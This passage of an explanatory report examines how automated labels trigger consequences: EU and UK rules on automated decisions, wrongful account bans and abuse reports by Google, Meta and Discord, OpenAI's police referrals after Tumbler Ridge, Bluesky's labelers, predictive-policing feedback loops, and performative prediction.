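In an Austrian case decided in February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court of Justice settled what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much a change in the personal data would have changed the outcome.

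For Baird, such an explanation might be that his claim would have scored below 0.10 if no other claimants had shared his address. He could respond that his landlord had split the house into flats, whereas he couldn't do much with the weights of forty variables.

A company that cites trade secrets to withhold an explanation must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The person can then get an explanation without the company publishing its model, though the process can be slow.

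Regulators applied these rules in 2025. Austria's data protection authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 after an energy supplier had turned away a customer because of an automated credit score. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give several customers adequate reasons when they asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit. A company can therefore break the law by explaining a decision poorly, even if it was allowed to automate that decision.

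### Changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal's explanatory text appears, with member states' edits, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Under the exception for contracts, a company could use a fully automated decision even if a human could have made the same decision. This would settle an argument over whether automation can be "necessary" when a bank can nearly always employ someone to read applications.

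EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a revised draft that restated people's right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing.

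Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the main GDPR changes as concerning pseudonymized data, sensitive data and AI training, and does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament still has to settle its position. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* reported on 23 November that negotiations between the institutions had not begun. The responsible commissioner hoped for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to a member of Parliament expected talks there to run past February. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

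In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organizations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

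Under the new British rules, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. DWP's caseworkers are probably meaningfully involved when they approve or refuse an advance, since they review the request without seeing the flag. But the pause before their review starts before anyone has considered the case. Whether the safeguards apply to the pause would depend on whether it is significant enough, and a one-day delay might not be. Ministers can make regulations defining meaningful human involvement, so they could settle some of these questions without new research on what reviewers do.

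### Should a scorer answer for its clients?

Credit agencies can fairly complain that the SCHUFA test makes their legal duties depend on choices they didn't make and may not be able to see. An agency may sell the same score to a bank that reads each application closely and to a phone company that rejects everyone below a cut-off. On the Court's reasoning, the agency has made an automated decision about the phone company's applicants but perhaps not about the bank's. Its duties can also change without any change to the model if its clients hire more loan officers or automate their refusals.

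An agency could protect itself by having every client promise not to rely heavily on the score. Clients could easily make that promise and might not change how they decide, so the test could add paperwork while hardly improving decisions.

But the agency designs and sells the score for use in lending, and only the agency knows how it works. It can ask clients for their refusal rates, or decline to supply those that reject people automatically without a lawful basis. The ruling doesn't excuse the client either, since a phone company that automatically rejects customers may be making its own automated decision, with its own duties.

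The complaint is strongest when someone uses a label for a purpose its author never intended. If Baird's council found his fraud status in a shared database and used it to judge his tax request, blaming the agency for the refusal would be harsh, unless the agency had good reason to expect it. Making the agency explain and correct the status would still be reasonable, because the council can do neither. The council should have to explain why it thought a suspended benefit payment was a reason to refuse him time to pay.

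## Account bans and police reports triggered by content moderation

An online platform usually defines its own labels, runs the software that assigns them, and decides what each one triggers. Its most serious label is child sexual exploitation. That label can lead the platform to remove a post, close the account behind it, lock the user out of every other service that uses the same login, and send a report to the police.

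Platforms look for child sexual abuse material in two main ways. Hash matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Many systems also accept near matches to catch cropped or recoloured copies, so they sometimes flag innocent pictures too. Platforms use trained classifiers to find new images. A classifier may detect a naked child quite reliably, but it can't determine why somebody took the picture.

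### What US law requires

Most of the large platforms are American, and federal law dictates less of this chain than people tend to assume.

| Step | Does US law require it? |
|---|---|
| Search uploads for abuse material | No |
| Report apparent abuse material the company knows about | Yes |
| Keep the reported material for a year | Yes |
| Remove the material | In effect, since knowingly distributing it is a crime |
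| Close the account | No |
| Close the user's other services | No |
| Investigate the user | No, the police decide |

Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that reviews them and passes them to police forces. A very large platform that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time, while the law largely shields companies from lawsuits over the reports they make. A company that considers only its legal risk will therefore report whenever it is in doubt. Nothing obliges it to close accounts just as readily, and a mistaken report has very different consequences from a mistaken account closure.

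Congress left searches by companies voluntary partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. If the law ordered companies to search, a court might treat them as agents of the state and throw out the evidence. Platforms also have a reason to have an employee view a file before reporting it, because some US courts, under the same amendment, require the police to get a warrant before opening a file that no employee has viewed.

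OpenAI sends many reports to the CyberTipline even though it isn't a social network. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for January to June 2026, about 700 a day. The number of people reported is probably lower, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image, as it explains in an earlier report on child safety.

### A father's photographs for the doctor

The best-known mistake of this kind happened in February 2021, and the New York Times reported it in August 2022. A father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's cloud storage. Google's classifier flagged a picture, and a human reviewer agreed. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs.

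Mark lost his email, his contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts elsewhere. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account.

Google had also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, messages, location history and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to tell Mark, but the phone number and email address had stopped working when Google closed the account.

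Google stood by its decision even after the police had closed the case. No rule made the account decision depend on the police finding, so each organization treated its own procedure as complete. The Times found a second father, in Houston, with nearly the same story. It also reported that NCMEC's 2021 count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims included both men's sons, which means the count included false positives.

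A human reviewer at Google saw the photograph but not the nurse's request for it. Google also pointed to a video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably an innocent family moment. Someone who has just agreed that a user makes abuse images will probably interpret such a video less charitably than someone who has not yet judged the user.

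### Meta's wrongful bans

*Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes waves of apparently unjustified bans on Instagram and Facebook in 2025, which many users blamed on Meta's AI moderation. In July 2025, the BBC reported on three men whom Instagram had banned for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. At least one also lost a linked Facebook account. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC contacted its press office.

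*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a New York Times investigation to describe the case of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, Meta labeled the content correctly but attributed it to the wrong person, and better image recognition would not have helped her. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success until the newspaper stepped in.

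A milder label can have the same result. In March 2026 Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms from deciding such appeals solely by automated means, so Meta's handling of the Hansons' case would be hard to defend if no person was involved.

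Meta said in March that it would give AI more power over bans and appeals, and it later laid off thousands of people, including some who did that work. Its spokesman told the Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That may well be true, and if so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools.

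But "13% fewer" is hard to interpret because Meta gave no starting figure. If the comparison is per decision, total wrongful bans still rise once the new tools make over about 15% more decisions than the staff did. If the same kind of system decides both the ban and the appeal, it may repeat its mistakes, even if they are rare.

### Discord's bans that outlasted the review

When an image resembled known harmful material, the chat service Discord's software was supposed to pause the user's uploads until someone on the safety team had reviewed the image. A bug caused the system to ban people instead, and prevented it from lifting the bans after staff had cleared the users.

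The bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 until early July, and then 200 more in a single weekend, according to the company's statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. The flagged pictures included chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft. Dellinger reports one user's claim that Discord labelled a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account. Discord referred only to "known harmful material", so it isn't clear how many of the roughly 8,400 accounts were flagged for child sexual abuse material.

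Discord's reviewers did their job, but the people they cleared stayed banned. If the link between label and action had worked as designed, the false matches would have been a small nuisance, since a user can wait a while to upload a picture. Reviewers seem to have had no quick way to notice that the bans remained, and Discord admitted that it should have caught the fault sooner.

Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that Discord said it had unbanned everyone, but that a note users attached to its post on X disputed this. The article calls 8,000 accounts a very small number next to Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. Like an agency's claim that it flags only 5% of honest claimants, that comparison is not enough to judge the matching without knowing how many correct matches Discord made in those two months.

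### Google's suspension of November 2026

On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. He had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email over a dispute about an AI tool. Two days later, Google said that its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use (Adamya Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).

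The label in this case, "possible hijacking", describes Noah as a likely victim, not an offender. Locking his account protects him if the label is right, but if it's wrong, he loses the same things that Mark lost. Noah's recovery process differed from Mark's. Google restored Noah's account within a day, after millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix it, whereas most people have only the appeal form.

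Google said it would greatly expand text-message verification so that more people can prove who they are and unlock their accounts themselves. This should reduce the harm from each false positive, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate. It would not have helped Mark, who lost his phone number along with his account.

Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained the same weekend that paying for fried chicken with his phone had led Google to freeze his payments account. The freeze stopped his advertising income and removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. He didn't say he had lost his whole account, although people who shared the story assumed he had. He wanted Google to block only the service with the problem. Google says it already does this when people misuse its AI products, after first warning them.

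### Why reversal rates don't measure errors

Users in the EU can challenge a platform's decision through its own complaint system. The European Commission said in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024, and that platforms had reversed around 30% of them, nearly 50 million. That percentage covers only the decisions users challenged, so it doesn't show how often platforms get decisions wrong overall.

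A low reversal rate on appeal can mean that a platform's bans were accurate or that its appeal process is bad. Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts and 500 of the bans are mistakes. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so 300 of those 500 do, along with 950 of the 9,500 whom the platform banned correctly. If careful staff review the 1,250 appeals and find every mistake, they reverse 300 bans, or 24%. If the platform instead uses software that usually upholds the first decision and corrects only 30 mistakes, the reversal rate is 2.4%. In both cases the initial error rate is 5%, and 200 innocent people never appeal.

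The European figures don't show that moderation errors are rare. Platforms record billions of moderation decisions a year in the EU, so 50 million reversals are a small fraction of the total. But that fraction counts everyone who gave up, or never learned they could appeal, as correctly moderated. It also gives a hidden comment the same weight as a closed account.

Users can next turn to independent dispute bodies, which overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the Commission. These were the disputes that people cared about most. Some of the reversals are weak evidence that the platform misjudged the content, because at least one body finds for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the material.

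A platform could measure its error rate by having reviewers check a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed. The reviewers would need to be able to ask the user for an explanation, because a reviewer who saw only Mark's photograph would have confirmed the mistake. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are, but platforms have a lot of freedom in choosing the measure.

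### What police and NCMEC say about the reports

NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million the year before. Part of the fall came from a new practice of bundling many reports of the same viral image into one. NCMEC classified 49% of the reports that companies sent in 2022 as containing enough information for the police to act on. It marked the rest "informational", meaning they lacked key details or concerned an image that had already spread widely.

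For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff from platforms and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Officers said they were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports to pursue first. Two reports can look alike even when one leads to a man abusing a child in his home and the other to someone who forwarded a tasteless joke. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States ranged from about 5% to 8%.

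Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and considered 48% of them irrelevant under German criminal law. A picture can break American law or a platform's rules without being a crime in Germany, so the 48% isn't a false positive rate. The other 52%, more than 106,000 reports, concerned apparent crimes, many of which the police were unlikely to find by themselves. A precision of 52% is easily good enough for a detective to open a file, but it's a poor basis for deleting somebody's email account.

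A company can also send so many reports that they stop being useful. Bloomberg wrote in January 2026 that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images found in AI training data. NCMEC called the reports "inactionable" because they lacked information about where the images came from. Amazon said it deliberately set a low threshold and accepted many false positives. That choice is cautious if one considers only Amazon's duty to report, but NCMEC staff have to process the reports.

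### Tumbler Ridge

A label can also lead to too little action. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but told the police about it only after the attack.

OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, according to a letter from the company's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen employees looked at the posts. They found that the user had misused the models "in furtherance of violent activities" (quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*), which was enough for a ban. But a police referral required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and they decided that the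 messages didn't meet that test.

The label set in motion a procedure that protected OpenAI's service but not the people around the user. Even that protection was incomplete, because the shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months before the letter and would have referred the account under the new ones. The new criteria no longer required a user to discuss a target, a method and a time. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it wrote this, so the letter is weak evidence that the June decision was unreasonable at the time. No one can know whether a referral would have stopped the attack.

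Deciding which banned users to report to the police is difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of those users will attack someone. If it reports all of them, the police get about 2,000 names for each attacker. If trained staff instead pick out four of the five attackers and 1% of everybody else, the police get 104 names, including 100 people who would not attack anyone. Many people would accept 100 needless visits to prevent four attacks, but they might not if the police did more than visit.

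A referral to the police can lead to detention. OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). To support its statement that referrals disrupt violent plots, the company linked to a report about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that OpenAI could have supplied.

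OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 200 referrals led to charges, or how many it made in earlier quarters. Its first six-monthly safety report is due in early 2027. In the first half of the year, it sent NCMEC over 60,000 child-safety reports a quarter, roughly 300 times as many. The gap is partly because the two problems differ in frequency and the NCMEC figure includes repeats, but also because the law requires OpenAI to report child-safety cases, while the company uses its own judgement about the other referrals.

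Canada's AI minister reacted quickly, asking OpenAI in March to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a procedure in which the first reviewers send possibly serious cases on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Users can appeal a ban, but the document mentions no way to contest a referral to the police, who would usually have the information before the person knew.

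Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and adopt crisis protocols for violence and self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Parminder Kumar Sharma, 2026), their central claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, a duty no court has ever applied to an AI company. The Canadian Press reported in October that OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case.

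Commentators disagree about the remedy. Van Dort wants a legal framework for reporting serious threats. The title of law professor Michael Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) suggests that he would rather make companies disclose how they decide. The DSA already obliges companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it isn't settled how far this covers a private conversation with a chatbot. A similar duty would require companies to report cases like Tumbler Ridge. If it penalized only failures to report, it would also give companies the same reason to over-report that they have with NCMEC.

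### Bluesky's separate labels

On Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, one party assigns a label and another decides what it does. Anyone can run a "labeler", a service that attaches short labels to posts or accounts. Users choose which labelers to follow and whether each label hides a post, puts a warning over it or does nothing. For example, someone who thinks a labeler is too strict about nudity can keep its spam warnings and ignore its other labels.

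In *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, Balduf, Tyson and colleagues (2024) collected 3.4 million label records from Bluesky. They found 62 labelers, 36 of which had issued at least one label. The busiest independent labeler marked pictures that lacked a text description for blind users, and another warned players of the game Final Fantasy 14 about spoilers. Such labels can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm.

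Bluesky reserves some labels for serious cases. Their names begin with an exclamation mark, and they work only when issued by the company's own labeler, which users can't unsubscribe from. One of them, "!takedown", removes a post or a whole account from the network. Labels for pornography and graphic media always block the content for users under 18.

Bluesky's labeler attached tags such as "porn" and "nudity" within seconds, which suggests that software applied them. Takedowns took longer. Balduf and colleagues infer that people deliberated over them, and call this reassuring. But they infer this only from timing, and the tags for spam and intolerance, which have milder effects than takedowns, were also slow, so some labels may be harder to automate. Bluesky also had only about half a million daily users during the period studied, and having people consider each takedown would be much harder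 on a network the size of Facebook.

Labelers on Bluesky can also publicly withdraw a label by reissuing it with a mark that cancels it, and they had done so 23,394 times. Every app that follows the labeler receives the correction through the same channel as the original label. At Discord, by contrast, staff cleared thousands of people, but their bans stayed in place.

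## Predictive policing and labels that produce their own evidence

Bluesky's labelers can withdraw a label once somebody notices that it is wrong. A wrong label is much harder to notice when acting on it creates records that seem to confirm it. The best-studied case is predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved.

Suppose a city has two districts, Northside and Southside, with equal amounts of crime. Police have recorded 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside, perhaps because their station is in Northside. Each day, the city's only patrol goes to the district with more recorded offences and records one offence there, as it would have in the other district. After 100 days, police have recorded 160 offences in Northside and still 40 in Southside.

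Northside's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, although crime itself hasn't changed. The forecast also looks accurate, because the patrol found an offence every time it followed the advice. Nobody can discover the mistake from these records, because they include no day when the patrol went to Southside. If the patrol had alternated between the districts, the totals would be 110 and 90, and Northside's share would have fallen to 55%.

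### When the loop runs away

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a less extreme rule than always patrolling the district with more records. Under their rule, the patrol visits each district in proportion to its records. They represented the records as balls in an urn, red for one district and black for the other. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

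With equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose odds depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With 60 red and 40 black, it will usually settle between 50% and 70%. The loop doesn't push the share to an extreme, but it doesn't correct the initial imbalance either, so the police could patrol indefinitely without learning that the districts have the same crime rate.

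If the crime rates differ even slightly, one district eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues proved this for an example in which a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second. The second district ends up with all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

This can take a very long time, however. If each district starts with 50 records, the urn's growth rates imply that the second would need over a trillion records before its share reached 90%. The loop is a practical problem when the districts differ more, when patrols go only to the top of the list, or when the software discards old records. In one simulation, each ball had a 1% chance of being removed every day. The simulation used the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, and estimates of drug use in place of the true crime rates.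 Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the area with 57% of the estimated crime.

Police also learn about crime from residents, whose reports don't depend on where patrols went. The table shows where the urn settles for three pairs of districts. The last column applies the formula Ensign and colleagues derived, giving equal weight to residents' reports and patrols' discoveries.

| Districts compared | Busier district's share of crime | Its share of patrols, using discoveries only | Its share of patrols, using both sources |
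|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% chance of finding a crime | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| Oakland's two areas with the most records | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| Oakland's top area and a random one | 61% | 100% | 66% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasize that reports from residents reduce the distortion without removing it. The remaining error of two to five percentage points is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one place. The danger is therefore greatest for offences such as drug use, which victims rarely report and police mostly find by looking. The table's figures hold only if residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. If people in one district distrust the police and don't call them, the records undercount crime there even before any patrol sets out.

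### Throwing away evidence on purpose

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some of what the patrols find. If police visit one district 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, they should ignore 90% of the offences they discover in the first and 10% in the second.

Suppose the patrol in the invented city goes to Northside on 60 days out of 100 and to Southside on the other 40, and finds one offence each day. The police keep 40% of the 60 Northside offences and 60% of the 40 Southside offences, which makes 24 from each. The new evidence correctly shows equal crime, and the old imbalance slowly fades. A department that doesn't want to discard more than half of the offences it finds could keep them all and give less weight to those from the area it patrols more often.

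The correction works on the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, then the best-known commercial product, the forecasts were noisy but stayed around the correct ratio. Without it, they fluctuated wildly between runs and didn't settle on that ratio.

The correction can't fix the original rule, under which no patrol ever visits Southside, because there are no Southside discoveries to keep. It also doesn't adjust for what officers do once they arrive. If they stop twice as many people per hour in Northside and so record twice as many offences, the corrected software will estimate that Northside has twice the crime.

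### What happened in Los Angeles

PredPol borrowed its method from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In a trial between 2011 and 2013, three Los Angeles police divisions sent patrols to places picked by such an algorithm on randomly chosen days, and to places picked by crime analysts on the other days. Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, who had helped found PredPol, and Matthew Valasik reported in 2018 that the racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

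This is decent evidence that the software was no more biased than the analysts it replaced. It doesn't show that either was fair, since both worked from police records and could have shared the same bias. The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Offences recorded on the algorithm's days went into the records the analysts used later, so any distortion would have spread to both groups. And the trial concerned burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so the urn model would predict only a modest distortion.

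An earlier paper on the trial reported that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those guided by analysts had no significant effect. But RAND, a research institute, found no significant fall in property crime when it evaluated a different forecasting programme in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2014. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. Patrols could in principle have lowered the hit rate by preventing the predicted crimes, but a Plainfield police captain said his force had hardly used the software.

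Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost.

### Lists of people

A label on a person can last for years, much longer than a forecast about a place, which expires after a shift or two. Three police forces have stopped using well-known lists of people labeled this way.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. The 2013 pilot list named 426 people, largely because police had arrested them with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. District commanders received the names and were supposed to arrange preventive contacts, but got little guidance on what the contacts should involve.

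Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND evaluated the pilot in 2016. People on the list were no more or less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

Police count a homicide victim whether or not the person was on a list, but an arrest depends partly on whom detectives think of first. The additional arrests could therefore reflect accurate predictions of who would shoot somebody, or closer police attention to the people listed. The list was supposed to protect people, but the count of homicide victims, which police attention couldn't inflate, showed no protective effect. The department replied that it had since improved the model. It stopped using the list in November 2019, and two months later the city's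 inspector general criticized the scores as unreliable and noted that they could count arrests that had never led to a conviction.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used arrest histories and other intelligence to list "prolific offenders" whom it expected to break the law again. The label triggered repeated visits by deputies, usually without a warrant or any particular crime to investigate. According to a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, deputies targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, about one in ten of them under 18. Deputies also fined families for overgrown grass and missing house numbers. A former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved or sued.

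Visits like these can produce their own justification, because an arrest at the door adds to the history that put the person on the list. The newspaper found that property crime had fallen about as much in neighbouring jurisdictions, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. That comparison can't separate the programme's effect from other differences between the counties, but it doesn't support the sheriff either. Four residents sued. The office ended the programme in 2023, and in a settlement the following year it admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights and paid $105,000.

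London's Gangs Matrix, which the Metropolitan Police set up after the 2011 riots, gave each person listed a score and a red, amber or green rating for the harm they might do. The label led to closer police attention, and the police shared it with councils, housing bodies and schools. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% of the 3,806 people on the matrix were Black. Later that year, the UK's data protection regulator found that the police had failed to distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people who had been removed.

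The best evidence for the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix came from a review for London's mayor, which found that people had fewer recorded offences and fell victim to crime less often after the police added them. But police tend to add people after a few months of unusually frequent offending or victimisation, and both usually fall after such a period whether or not anybody intervenes. To show that the Matrix helped, the review would have needed to compare these people with similar people whom the police had left off it. In 2022 the police conceded in a legal settlement that they had run the Matrix unlawfully, and they abandoned it in February 2024.

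### What police used next

These failures more often ended particular products than predictive policing itself. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another American company, hired Geolitica's engineers and sells ResourceRouter, which directs police patrols. London's police replaced the Matrix with a new scoring system, the Violence Harm Assessment.

Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 32 UK police forces had used tools that forecast crime by place and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. That August, the British government announced funding for a live national map to show where crime is likely to happen. It wanted prototypes by April 2026 and a working system by 2030.

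Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, and police can still use software to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

### Retraining on the model's own effects

A benefits agency can create the same loop. If Colin Baird's agency trains its next model on claims it closed for missed deadlines but recorded as prevented fraud, the model may rate shared addresses like his as more suspicious than before.

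Suppose 1% of claims from shared addresses are really fraudulent. Suppose each percentage point of predicted risk also adds half a point to the recorded fraud rate, because the agency holds more payments and more honest people miss the deadline. The first model correctly predicts 1%, but the recorded rate rises to 1.5%. The agency retrains the model to predict 1.5%, and the recorded rate rises to 1.75%. After several rounds, both settle at 2%. The prediction now matches the records, but half of the recorded fraud is an effect of the model.

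Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of problem a general form. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result when an organization uses that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

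Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, so θ affects only the loss. Here θ also affects the data, so "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would produce.

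In the example, predicting 2% is stable, with an average squared error of 0.0196 when recorded fraud counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Predicting 0% triggers no extra holds, so recorded fraud stays at 1% and the average squared error is 0.0100. But if the agency retrained that model on its own data, the prediction would rise to 1% and then to 2%, where the error is higher.

A stable model is also much easier to recognize than an optimal one. A developer can check for stability by retraining once. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that certifying a model as optimal requires considering how every possible alternative would perform on the data that would result from deploying it, most of which nobody has seen.

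Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining settles. It does so if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The other two terms describe the loss. A larger γ means that the loss curves more steeply around its lowest point, which holds the model in place. A larger β means that changes in the data or the settings can alter the slope of the loss more sharply. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model at least by the factor εβ ÷ γ.

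With squared error, γ ÷ β is 1, and in the example ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every round. If each predicted point added 1.2 points of recorded fraud, the predictions would rise from 1% to 2.2% to 3.64% and keep rising until something else stopped them. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie fairly close together when the condition holds and the loss doesn't react too strongly to changes in the data. In the example, the stable prediction of 2% is close to the optimal prediction of 0%, but its error is almost twice as large.

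### Why thresholds break the guarantee

The condition requires that a small change in the model have only a small effect. A trigger rule violates this, because a claim at 0.099 gets paid and one at 0.101 doesn't.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to a benefits agency, retraining never settles on a stable model because none exists. If the agency forecasts at least 50% fraud, it checks so thoroughly that nobody cheats, and if it forecasts less, it doesn't check and everybody cheats. An agency that forecasts 100% therefore finds no fraud, so it retrains, forecasts 0% and drops the checks. Everybody then cheats, and the next retraining brings the forecast back to 100%.

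In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) propose stabilizing such feedback loops by choosing at random among several models. They prove that some mixture of models is always stable, however abruptly people react to predictions. To find one, an organization must deploy roughly d × log(1 ÷ error) models, where d is the number of settings in the model, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

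That is an exponential improvement on earlier methods when the permitted error is small, but it may still be too slow for a public agency. A simple model with a weight for each of the forty facts about Baird would need around 180 versions to reach an error of 0.01, leaving out constants. If the agency released one a month, this would take 15 years. The agency would also have to tell two identical claimants that the model used for each of them was chosen at random.

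### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

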